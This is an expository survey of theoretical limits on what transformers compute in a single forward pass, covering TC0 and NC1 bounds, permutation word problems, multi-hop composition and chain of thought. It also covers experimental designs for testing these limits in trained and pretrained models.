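# Empirical tests of what transformers can compute in one forward pass: parity, state tracking and multi-hop composition

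## What can a transformer compute in one forward pass, in theory?

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2020, researchers have studied transformers using circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits needed to solve them. They proved that a transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate reasoning is limited to what shallow circuits can compute. As inputs get longer, it very probably becomes unable to solve some step-by-step problems, though most of these results depend on an unproved conjecture about circuits. Other researchers then tested small transformers that they trained themselves, as well as full-sized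 language models, on the problems from these theorems.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A transformer works on symbols called tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single characters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the network processes them. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the input. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

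In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one over j. Position i then receives Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, the weighted sum of the values vⱼ. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, after which the network converts the vector at the final position into one output token.

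A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, which makes it fast to train on parallel hardware but limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Each vector depends only on vectors in the layer below, so a network with L layers can carry information through at most L sequential steps. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt does not increase the serial depth available in one forward pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe it as adding width instead, because each layer has more vectors and does more work in parallel, while the number of layers stays fixed.

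A token that the model writes and then reads back adds depth, because it returns the result of the whole stack to the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. With T written tokens, information can go through T passes in sequence. This is called chain of thought (CoT), and a test that forbids it is a no-CoT test. Written tokens add depth only if their content depends on the computation. Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, carry no result from one pass to the next, so they add only width.

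### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, and one gate outputs the circuit's answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time it needs when gates work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes are defined by limits on how size and depth may grow with n. The three classes relevant here all have polynomial size (for example, n² or n³ gates, but not 2ⁿ).

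AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Adding two n-bit numbers is in AC0, but mathematicians have proved unconditionally that parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) and majority are not.

TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Because such a gate counts in a single step, TC0 includes summing n numbers, multiplication, division, sorting and parity.

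NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n.

AC0 lies strictly inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, it is not even known whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can simulate transformers with a fixed number of layers d in which every number has at most c·log n bits, a condition known as log precision. The proof builds the circuit layer by layer. A function of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can hold its complete table of answers. Such circuits can compute the feed-forward step and the match between two positions, whatever these functions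 are. The attention step also requires a sum over all n positions, and majority gates can add n such numbers (approximately, with rounding) in some constant depth D. Each layer adds a depth of 9 + 2D, and the whole network has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d, which does not depend on n.

Higher numerical precision does not appear to get around the bound. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. Lower precision makes the bound tighter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth with a constant number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC0. Such a model cannot represent an average over all n positions once n is large, and without that average it cannot count.

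Log precision is the standard assumption in this literature, although real models use a constant number of bits, usually 16 or 32, which would suggest comparing them with AC0. Log precision gives a network just enough bits to point to any position in its input, which practical models can do at the lengths they handle. The choice matters most for parity, which is possible with log precision but provably impossible with constant precision.

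Both bounds are close to tight if the model's vectors can grow polynomially with the input length. Li and colleagues also showed that, under this condition, transformers can compute everything in AC0 at constant precision and everything in TC0 at log precision. Real models have vectors of a fixed size, so they may be unable to do a task even if it is in TC0.

### Composing permutations

The standard test problem for these limits is the word problem. Given a list of elements of a group (a set with an associative multiplication, an identity and inverses), compute their product. Permutations make a good example, since multiplying them means carrying them out one after another. Take five objects in a row, A B C D E, and three instructions:

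| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| P: the object in place 1 moves to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, the one in 3 to 1 | C A B D E |
| Q: swap places 1 and 2, and swap places 4 and 5 | A C B E D |
| R: the object in place 3 moves to place 4, the one in 4 to 5, the one in 5 to 3 | A C D B E |

The product of the three is a single permutation that leaves A and E in place and cycles the other three. The order matters, since applying Q before P turns the row into C B D A E instead.

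The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5. Sixty of them are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them, and these form the group A5. P, Q and R all belong to A5. A model that guesses on the A5 word problem is right one time in 60.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses word problems as a general model of state tracking, which means working out a system's current state from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Parity is the smallest case, and is like tracking a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves unchanged. The S5 problem covers a text such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5" followed by a question about where ball 5 ended up. The paper also proves that following a chess game contains the S5 problem if the notation gives only each move's source and target squares.

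Going through the list from left to right takes n − 1 multiplications in a row. But the multiplications can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as the elements stay in order. In the example above, Q and R together swap places 1 and 2 and swap places 3 and 4, and applying this combined step after P again gives the row A C D B E. So a circuit can multiply neighbours in pairs, all at the same time, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on up a balanced tree. Each round halves the number of elements, so 8 elements take 3 rounds and 128 take 7. In general it takes about log₂ n rounds, and each multiplication is a lookup in a fixed table, which has 60 × 60 entries for A5. The word problem of every finite group is therefore in NC1.

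With this method, the number of layers a transformer needs grows slowly with the length of the input, because doubling the length adds only one round. If a layer could merge blocks of eight elements instead of pairs, 128 elements would take only 3 rounds. Under either scheme, a fixed number of layers is too few once the input is long enough, but the theorems do not establish whether this happens at lengths that anyone tests.

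### Why A5 is hard and other groups are not

Some groups allow a parallel shortcut, a shallow method that reaches the result without computing each step in turn. The simplest are commutative groups, where order doesn't matter. In Z60 (addition modulo 60), the result depends only on how often each element occurs, which majority gates can count in constant depth.

The same trick works for solvable groups, which are built from commutative pieces. One example is A4, the group of the twelve even permutations of four objects. Four of these permutations, the identity and the three double swaps, commute with one another. Every element of A4 can be written as vc^a, where v is one of these four, c is a fixed three-cycle, and a is 0, 1 or 2. A long product then has the form v₁c^(a₁)v₂c^(a₂)v₃c^(a₃)…, and we can move all the powers of c to the right-hand end. Moving c^(a₁) past v₂ changes v₂ into one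 of the four commuting permutations, determined by v₂ and a₁. Similarly, what v₃ becomes depends only on v₃ and a₁ + a₂ modulo 3. A circuit can compute all these running totals at once by counting, look up the altered v's, and then multiply them by counting again, because they commute. This takes two stages of counting for a list of any length. A solvable group with more pieces needs more stages, but their number depends on the group and not on n.

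A5 has no such pieces. Its only normal subgroups (the kind that can be split off in this way) are the trivial one and A5 itself, so the method cannot start. For S5, the method can split off parity, which is whether a permutation is even or odd, but what remains is A5.

The main evidence that other methods fail too is a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989. It says that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple rewriting. His construction encodes logic in permutations. Let "false" be the identity and "true" a cycle of all five objects. For two permutations p and q, the word pqp⁻¹q⁻¹ equals the identity if either of them is the identity. In A5, one can choose the five-cycles for p and q so that the word equals another five-cycle when both are true. The word then computes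 AND, and its result can be used in the next gate. Every level of gates makes the word four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a word of length n^(2c), which is still polynomial. In a solvable group, these nested words all equal the identity after a fixed number of levels.

So if TC0 circuits could solve A5, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The claim that A5 is hard for a single forward pass is therefore exactly as certain as the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

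In this form the theorem shows only that a shallow circuit must fail on some input. Experiments measure average accuracy, so a circuit that failed on one list in a billion would look perfect. He and colleagues close this gap for A5, building on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, draw random elements h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ by hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list is completely random, but neighbouring h's cancel in the product, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer from the new one. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could therefore run it on many randomized copies of a hard list and work out the true product from the pattern of its answers. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, the accuracy of any shallow circuit on random A5 words is at most 1/60 + n^(−k), for every constant k and all sufficiently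 long inputs. For S5, a shallow circuit can tell whether the product is even or odd and guess among the 60 remaining permutations, so its accuracy should be 1/60, compared with 1/120 for blind guessing.

### Predictions for the tasks

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal chose A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60 because all three groups have 60 elements, so any difference in difficulty comes from the multiplication rule rather than the number of possible answers. The table lists these groups with the other tasks researchers have used, assuming a transformer of fixed depth and log precision that answers in one forward pass.

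| Task | Prediction for one forward pass | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems of A5 and S5 | Outside reach for long inputs | Conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Word problems of solvable groups (Z60, A4 × Z5) | Inside TC0 | Proved |
| Parity | Inside TC0, but outside AC0 and so impossible at constant precision | Both proved |
| Multiplication of two n-digit integers | Inside TC0, outside AC0 | Both proved |
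| Connectivity of an undirected graph | Outside reach for large graphs | Conditional on TC0 ≠ L |
| Connectivity of a directed graph | Outside reach for large graphs | Conditional on TC0 ≠ NL |
| A fixed number of factual hops | Inside TC0 | Proved |

L is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NL is the same class for a nondeterministic computer. Both contain NC1, so the two assumptions behind the graph connectivity results are weaker than TC0 ≠ NC1 and a bit safer to believe. Under the still weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ P, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem also rules out solving systems of linear equations.

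If a problem is inside TC0, some constant-depth circuit can compute it. This establishes expressivity but leaves open learnability, which is whether training finds such a solution. Parity is a well-known example of the gap between the two.

A factual hop is one lookup in a chain. Going from a person to her mother and then to the mother's profession takes two hops. Any fixed number of hops takes constant depth, but this guarantee no longer holds if the number of hops grows with the input. Even following one ball through n permutations, which is a chain of n lookups, is as hard as the S5 problem.

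### Function composition without conjectures

Membership in TC0 also leaves open how many layers each hop requires, which matters a lot for real models. Two results address this without relying on unproved assumptions.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a single attention layer. The prompt lists the values of a function g ("the mother of John is Helen") and a function f ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for f(g(x)), the profession of John's mother. Let n be the number of people, H the number of attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel within a layer), d the dimension of the vectors and p the number of bits per number. If H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n, the layer cannot answer all such questions correctly.

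In the argument, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to find f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends g(x). Faye does not know which value of f Xavier will need, so she has to send her full table, which takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer bits, two different tables must produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is the true one. An attention layer is limited in the same way, because the tokens that describe f contribute to the query position only through a weighted sum and a normalising constant, which together are d + 1 numbers of p bits per head.

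The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If the layer falls short by R bits, it answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of questions wrongly, averaged over all functions and queries. For example, a toy layer with 4 heads, d = 63 and 16-bit numbers can pass on only 4,096 bits. With 1,024 people, the table of f takes 10,240 bits, so R is 6,144 and at least 20 per cent of the answers are wrong. The minimum error rate given by the theorem never exceeds one third.

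This proof doesn't apply to two layers, since the query position can then fetch g(x) in one layer and f(g(x)) in the next. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for deeper decoders. In its task, the model has to apply L functions in sequence, and each step after the first also needs a number given at the very end of the prompt. Earlier positions can't attend to the end, so the model can't combine the functions in advance. A decoder with L layers fails at this task whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). With one more layer, a network whose size grows only as a power of log n can do it.

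This is the first unconditional limit on decoders with several layers, and it agrees with the intuition that each hop requires a layer. Numerically, the bound is very weak. Its exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, so for a network of realistic width the theorem applies only to absurdly long inputs. It also depends on the decoder's one-way attention. An encoder, in which all positions attend to each other, needs only about log L layers for the same task, and Chen and colleagues argue that proving a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

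### What chain of thought adds

All these limits loosen when the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers. For the word problem, it can write the product of the first two elements, then the product of the first three, and so on. Each new token requires one multiplication, which a single forward pass can do for any n.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. If that number grows only like log n, the model can solve only problems in L, so it cannot solve directed graph connectivity unless L equals NL. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, and therefore to solve the word problems of A5 and S5. On the order of n² tokens are enough for directed graph connectivity. With polynomially many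 tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The construction writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and uses attention to find what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step, but the upper limits hold without these assumptions.

Li and colleagues got a similar result for constant precision, where a single pass can compute the least. A transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates, using vectors whose dimension grows only as log n. Writing a logarithmic number of tokens again adds almost nothing, and the model stays in AC0.

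The claim that writing intermediate steps helps with A5 also depends on an unproven assumption, that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, a constant-depth circuit could solve A5 and the separation would vanish. The function-composition task of Chen and colleagues gives an unconditional separation. A one-layer transformer that writes L steps solves it at small size, while L layers without writing need a width that grows polynomially with the input. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) also proves unconditionally that, for any reasonable step count r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problems with on the order of r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). Its method gives no result for chains shorter than the input, where users would most like to save tokens.

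These theorems, again, are about what some setting of the weights can do. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) also proved a result about training. For a one-layer transformer on a synthetic state-tracking task, they showed that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a step-by-step solution to an NC1-complete problem. On S5-type permutation tasks, the learned solution worked only on inputs up to a constant factor longer than the training examples, until they trained the model further on longer chains of reasoning it had generated itself.

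## How can a theorem about very long inputs be tested on a finite model?

The theorems in the previous section describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit. A real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, and researchers test it at only a few lengths. Strictly speaking, such tests can neither confirm nor refute the theorems. A transformer that correctly multiplies 128 elements of A5 may still fail on a million, and one that fails on 16 may do so for reasons unrelated to its depth.

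A shallow circuit can solve any task at a single input length if it is large enough, because, as He and colleagues point out, it can store the answer to every possible input in a table. For eight elements of A5, this table has 60^8 entries, or about 170 trillion. The theorems exclude such tables only because the input length n keeps growing while the circuit's size must stay below some fixed power of n. An experiment therefore needs either a numerical bound or a pattern across several lengths, depths or tasks that a depth limit would produce and other causes would not.

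### Putting numbers into a theorem

The function-composition theorem of Chen and colleagues looks like the best candidate for a bound with numbers, since it needs no conjecture and a model's specification supplies every quantity except n. Solving its condition, Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), for n gives the shortest prompt at which a decoder with L layers is guaranteed to fail:

n* = (Hdp)^(2^(4L))

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated n* for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. The model has 28 layers with 28 heads each, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, so Hdp is 57,344. The exponent 2^(4 × 28) is about 5 × 10^33, which makes n* roughly 10^(10^34) tokens. The prompts in the experiments had a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

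Most of this comes from the number of layers, but the proof is also very loose. A single layer of the same width would still have an n* of 57,344^16, or about 10^76 tokens, whereas the one-layer theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to such a layer when the prompt describes about 4,700 people. Nobody has a similarly tight result for 28 layers. Kurtulush registered the study in advance as a test of the theorem's predictions, but later described the theorem as only a motivation for it.

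The TC0 results don't give the input length at which a transformer has to fail on A5. That length may depend on the transformer's depth and size, and the conjecture provides no way to calculate it.

### Opaque serial depth

Another approach starts from the network instead of the task. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much serial computation a particular model can do between two human-readable points.

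Opaque serial depth is defined by treating the network as a circuit whose wires carry real numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a piecewise analytic function (a smooth function, possibly with breaks) to one number. The network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size polynomial in the number of parameters. This size limit again rules out lookup tables. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth between interpretable points. If every token counts as interpretable, that is the depth of one forward pass.

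For example, a layer of four neurons with four inputs each takes four steps: one for the products, two for adding four numbers in pairs, and one for the activation function. Adding up T numbers takes log₂ T steps, which is why the length of the prompt enters the results for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google:

| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
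| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Unlike n*, these numbers apply to real models at the lengths people use. But they are only upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is probably intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives a valid bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the one that follows from the architecture. Their automatic calculator misses some simplifications, so it gives 14,856 for the largest model instead of the 11,662 they found by hand. A shallower circuit may exist, which would lower the bound further.

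The calculation also ignores the values of the weights, so a Gemma 3 27B with random weights, which can't do anything useful, gets the same bound as the trained model. The bound limits how long a chain of dependent steps could be, but it therefore doesn't show that the model can carry out a useful chain of anything like that length.

The bound is also far too loose to predict failures on permutations. If we number the elements of A5 from 0 to 59, multiplying two of them takes three gate steps: multiply the first number by 60, add the second, and look up the result with a piecewise function. The tree method from the previous section needs 7 rounds for 128 elements, or 21 steps, so if a model with a bound of 11,662 fails at this length, the bound does not explain the failure.

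### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues instead derive an accuracy that experiments can be compared with. They define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For a fixed depth d and size exponent s, the ceiling at length n is the maximum of

Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

over all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most n^s, where x is a random input and y(x) its correct answer. The circuits may also use random bits. One has to fix d and s first, since otherwise the lookup table would give every task a ceiling of 1. A model that answers in one forward pass, or in any constant number of passes, cannot beat the ceiling for some d and s that depend on the model.

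This gives three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. It is average-case serial if, for long inputs, the ceiling on their accuracy stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, and maximally serial if that ceiling falls to the guessing baseline. If the usual conjecture holds, random A5 words are maximally serial, but random S5 words are only average-case serial because of the even-or-odd shortcut.

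The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of group. Suppose almost every list contains at most three elements other than the identity. A shallow circuit can find those elements by counting and multiply them with a lookup table, so its accuracy ceiling on A5 approaches 1. The task is still inherently serial because some rare lists remain hard, but high accuracy on inputs drawn this way would not be evidence about depth.

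A known ceiling also helps identify partial solutions. On A4 × Z5, whose ceiling is 1, a circuit that only counts can narrow the product down to four candidates, which differ in the double swap they contain, so it is right a quarter of the time. A model that scores 25 per cent has probably learned to count but not learned the rest of the shallow solution.

### Four test designs

The most direct test keeps the number of layers fixed and lengthens the input. If depth is the limit, accuracy should be close to 1 up to some length and then fall to the ceiling, which is 1/60 for A5. A more precise test uses a model that gives the running product at every position. It should lose track at the same position however long the rest of the list is. The models need enough training at each length, since poor length generalisation would otherwise look like a depth limit. At 256 elements, the training budget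 that He and colleagues used was too small even for commutative groups, so they left that length out of their main comparison.

On ordinary benchmarks, the number of steps in a problem can stand in for input length. Kurtulush sorted the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, by the number of calculations they require. Without CoT, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54 per cent of one-step problems, 18 per cent of those with four to six steps, and 7 per cent of those with seven or more, though there were only 14 of these. With CoT it solved over 90 per cent in every group, so the longer problems can't have been much harder to understand. A depth limit could cause this decline, but so could ordinary mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, all k steps succeed with probability q^k, which falls as k grows even without a depth limit.

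Adding layers at a fixed length should reverse the failure, and how much it helps gives a clue about the model's method. If each layer carries out one step of the sequence, the length a model can handle grows in proportion to its number of layers, whereas if each layer merges pairs of neighbouring blocks, one more layer doubles that length. Extra layers also add parameters, so a good comparison includes a wider network with fewer layers and the same number of parameters. If that network improves just as much, the gain probably doesn't come from depth.

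The effect of depth is difficult to isolate with pretrained models, because the available ones also differ in many other ways. In Kurtulush's tests without chain of thought, Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, solved 40 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 23 per cent for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B. But Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and solved only 14 per cent. The larger Qwen model is also wider than the smaller one, and three models are too few to separate the effect of depth from those of the other differences.

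Comparing matched tasks avoids many of these problems, because the same architecture can be used throughout. The groups A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60 suit this test because they differ only in their multiplication tables. If the boundary between TC0 and NC1 explains a model's failure on A5, the model should still do well on Z60 and A4 × Z5 at lengths where its accuracy on A5 has fallen to 1/60. If it fails on all three at the same length, the boundary doesn't explain the failure. He and colleagues expected pretrained models to need their chains of thought much less on the two solvable groups, but this was wrong.

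The remaining design is for models that write a chain of thought. A researcher lets the model write its chain, replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, random tokens or copies of the question, and then forces an answer. For long A5 words, accuracy should fall to 1/60 regardless of how the model was trained, because the model then has only a single pass over a longer input.

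However, a model that has learned to rely on its chain may fail without it even if the ceiling is 1. He and colleagues tested four open-weight models on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and found that erasing the chain lowered each model's accuracy by between 52 and 60 percentage points. This shows that these models use their chains, but the benchmark's ceiling is unknown, so a different model might manage without one.

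Shortening or shuffling the chain is informative only if the model stays accurate, which shows that the answer can still be read from what is left. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone. He and colleagues constructed two transformers that write identical chains for A5, ending with many copies of the answer. One outputs the most frequent token in the chain, so shuffling doesn't affect its accuracy. The other checks whether the chain is in order and outputs a fixed symbol if it isn't, so shuffling reduces its accuracy almost to chance.

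### Other causes of the same failures

Several other problems can produce the patterns that a depth limit would. Most of them have a fairly simple control:

| Cause | How it resembles a depth limit | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't find a solution that exists | The model fails on a task it could represent | Supervise every step; include tasks with a ceiling of 1 |
| Poor length generalisation | Accuracy falls on longer inputs | Train at every test length |
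| Vectors too small or too imprecise | Long inputs contain more than the model can store | Vary width and precision with the layers fixed |
| Mistakes in single steps | Accuracy falls as steps accumulate | Measure accuracy on one step and compare with q^k |
| Trouble finding items in the prompt | Longer prompts cause more errors | Add a retrieval task of the same length |
| Missing facts, or facts stored where a later step can't use them | Two-hop questions fail | Test each fact separately, then vary which facts the model combines |
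| Reliance on a written chain | Erasing the chain hurts | Erase it on a task with a ceiling of 1 |
| Prompt or answer format | The model is cut off or answers in the wrong form | Use the same format for an easy task |

The first of these can be severe. Small models that He and colleagues trained on final answers alone did no better than guessing, even on Z60 with eight elements, which is well within the models' capacity.

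A test can also miss a depth limit if the model saw the questions during training or can pick the right option from superficial features of the wording. Kurtulush found that CoT made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where models scored between 69 and 95 per cent without it. This could mean that the questions need little serial depth, or that the models had memorised many of the answers. Memorisation is a less likely explanation of the GSM8K results, because CoT still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points when the problems had new names and numbers.

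Writing a chain also gives a model more total computation, whatever the chain's content. As Kurtulush acknowledges, comparing a short answer with a long chain therefore can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra computation. Comparing the chain with filler of the same length is better, because the number of positions stays the same and only the content is lost.

### Making a model answer at once

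Researchers can easily test a single forward pass in a small network trained from scratch, because they can read the answer directly from the output of that pass. A language model takes m passes to generate m tokens, so the cleanest solution is to ask for a one-token answer and ignore everything after it. *Estimating GPT 6 Astra's no CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a recent OpenAI model, uses 37 benchmarks, of which 31 need a single forward pass and 6 require a longer answer.

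Many answers take several tokens. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of answer tokens leaves the model within the same circuit class. If the answer grows with the input, as the product of two large numbers does, the model runs another forward pass for each digit, and the answer works partly as its own chain of thought.

A common method is to limit the length of the reply. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens for GSM8K and the multiple-choice tests, 64 for harder maths problems and 256 for writing code. But 32 tokens are enough for a short calculation before the answer, which would make a model look more capable in one pass than it is. The limit can also make a model look less capable if it starts to reason and runs out of tokens before it answers. Kurtulush argues that 32 tokens must be enough because the models did well on MMLU and ARC under the same limit. Those tests only need a letter,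 though, and models are much less likely to start reasoning on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended maths.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured this difference. They gave six language models yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended maths problems, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text before the answer contained an actual step of reasoning. Its judgments matched human annotators' 98.8 per cent of the time on average. The researchers first disabled thinking in the models' settings (Gemini-3-Flash only offered a "minimal" setting), then added an instruction to answer directly without reasoning. For the four models that allowed it, they also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply so that the answer should come next.

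| Type of question | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking disabled | With the added instruction | Accuracy of four models, thinking disabled | Accuracy with a prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

Disabling thinking barely reduced reasoning on open-ended maths, because the models wrote their steps in the ordinary reply instead. Adding the instruction helped, but most replies still contained reasoning. A maths score from either condition is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in one pass, unless the researchers remove the replies that contain written steps.

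Posing the same problem as a yes/no question reduces visible reasoning. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, with thinking disabled, on a set of multiple-choice maths questions and on versions rewritten to ask whether a proposed answer was correct. The model reasoned visibly on 87 per cent of the original questions but only 37 per cent of the rewritten ones. However, yes/no questions also raise the guessing baseline to one half, and checking an answer may require fewer steps than finding one.

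Disabling thinking can fail in other ways too. Reasoning models normally write their reasoning in a marked block before the reply, so a tester can try to prevent it by inserting a block that is empty or says the thinking is finished. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, some models resume thinking anyway. Sometimes they write another marker to close the block, which is easy to detect, but sometimes they continue reasoning in the reply.

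Prefilling is stricter, because it leaves no room for reasoning before the answer should begin. Lei and colleagues started the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Some models then reasoned inside the box, while others gave an answer, explained it and revised it. The researchers counted only the answer in the first box, and accuracy on open-ended maths fell by 51 percentage points. Part of this fall may come from the unusual format, since accuracy also fell by 9 points on yes/no questions, where there was hardly any visible reasoning to suppress.

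He et al. combined several of these methods. They closed the thinking block, prevented the model from opening a new one, and prefilled the beginning of the final answer. They allowed up to 64 tokens for maths problems, so the model could still do a short calculation inside the answer box. In their permutation test, the model had to name an orientation in at most 24 tokens, which left much less room for intermediate steps.

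## Do transformers trained from scratch fail at composing permutations where theory predicts?

In the most direct tests of the theory, researchers train small transformers only on word problems. They can generate as much data as they like and choose the number of layers. The results on A5 mostly agree with the theory, but the same models also fail on several easier problems, including some that a shallow circuit can solve.

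### Training with and without a chain

Li and colleagues ran one of the first such tests in 2024. They trained transformers of several depths from random weights, separately for each task and input length, and used new examples at every training step. For permutations of five objects, they compared three kinds of training. In the base condition, they trained the model to output only the final product. In the chain condition, they trained it to write out the partial products one by one, with each fed back as input, and end with the answer. In the hint condition, they trained it to output the same partial products at the matching input positions, within one forward pass.

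The hint condition controls for the extra information in a chain of thought. A model trained on chains gets a correct label for every step, which could help it even if the serial computation didn't matter. A model trained with hints gets the same labels but can't use its own output as input.

Without a chain of thought, accuracy on S5 was usually about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. This score evidently refers to single entries of the permutation, since guessing a whole permutation would succeed only 1 time in 120. Only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well, and the difference was largest for shallow models. A chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it.

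On addition modulo 7, where counting is enough, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, though a chain of thought still helped on longer inputs. A depth limit would produce this contrast with S5, but the two tasks also differ in size, since the multiplication table of S5 has 14,400 entries and the table for addition modulo 7 has 49.

### How much depth each group needs

Merrill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60, which all have 60 elements. They also compared transformers with two other kinds of network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and updates a state vector with a nonlinear function, so its serial depth grows with the input. A state-space model also carries a state from token to token, but its update is linear:

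hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ is the state, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Because the updates are linear, a computer can calculate all the states in parallel. In S4, an early state-space model, Aᵢ is the same at every step, and in the more recent Mamba it is diagonal. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers, because TC0 circuits can compute long products of either kind of matrix. They also built a variant called IDS4, in which Aᵢ is a full matrix that depends on the token. Such matrices can represent permutations, so multiplying them composes the permutations.

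The networks had to output the running product at every position, which provides as many labels as the hints of Li and colleagues. The training data also included all 3,600 two-element lists, which make up the whole multiplication table. For each list length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on new lists.

RNNs and IDS4 needed only one layer for every group and length tested, so the data and labels were good enough for a network with a suitable architecture to learn the task. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 lists got longer, which fits the theory. Transformers always needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

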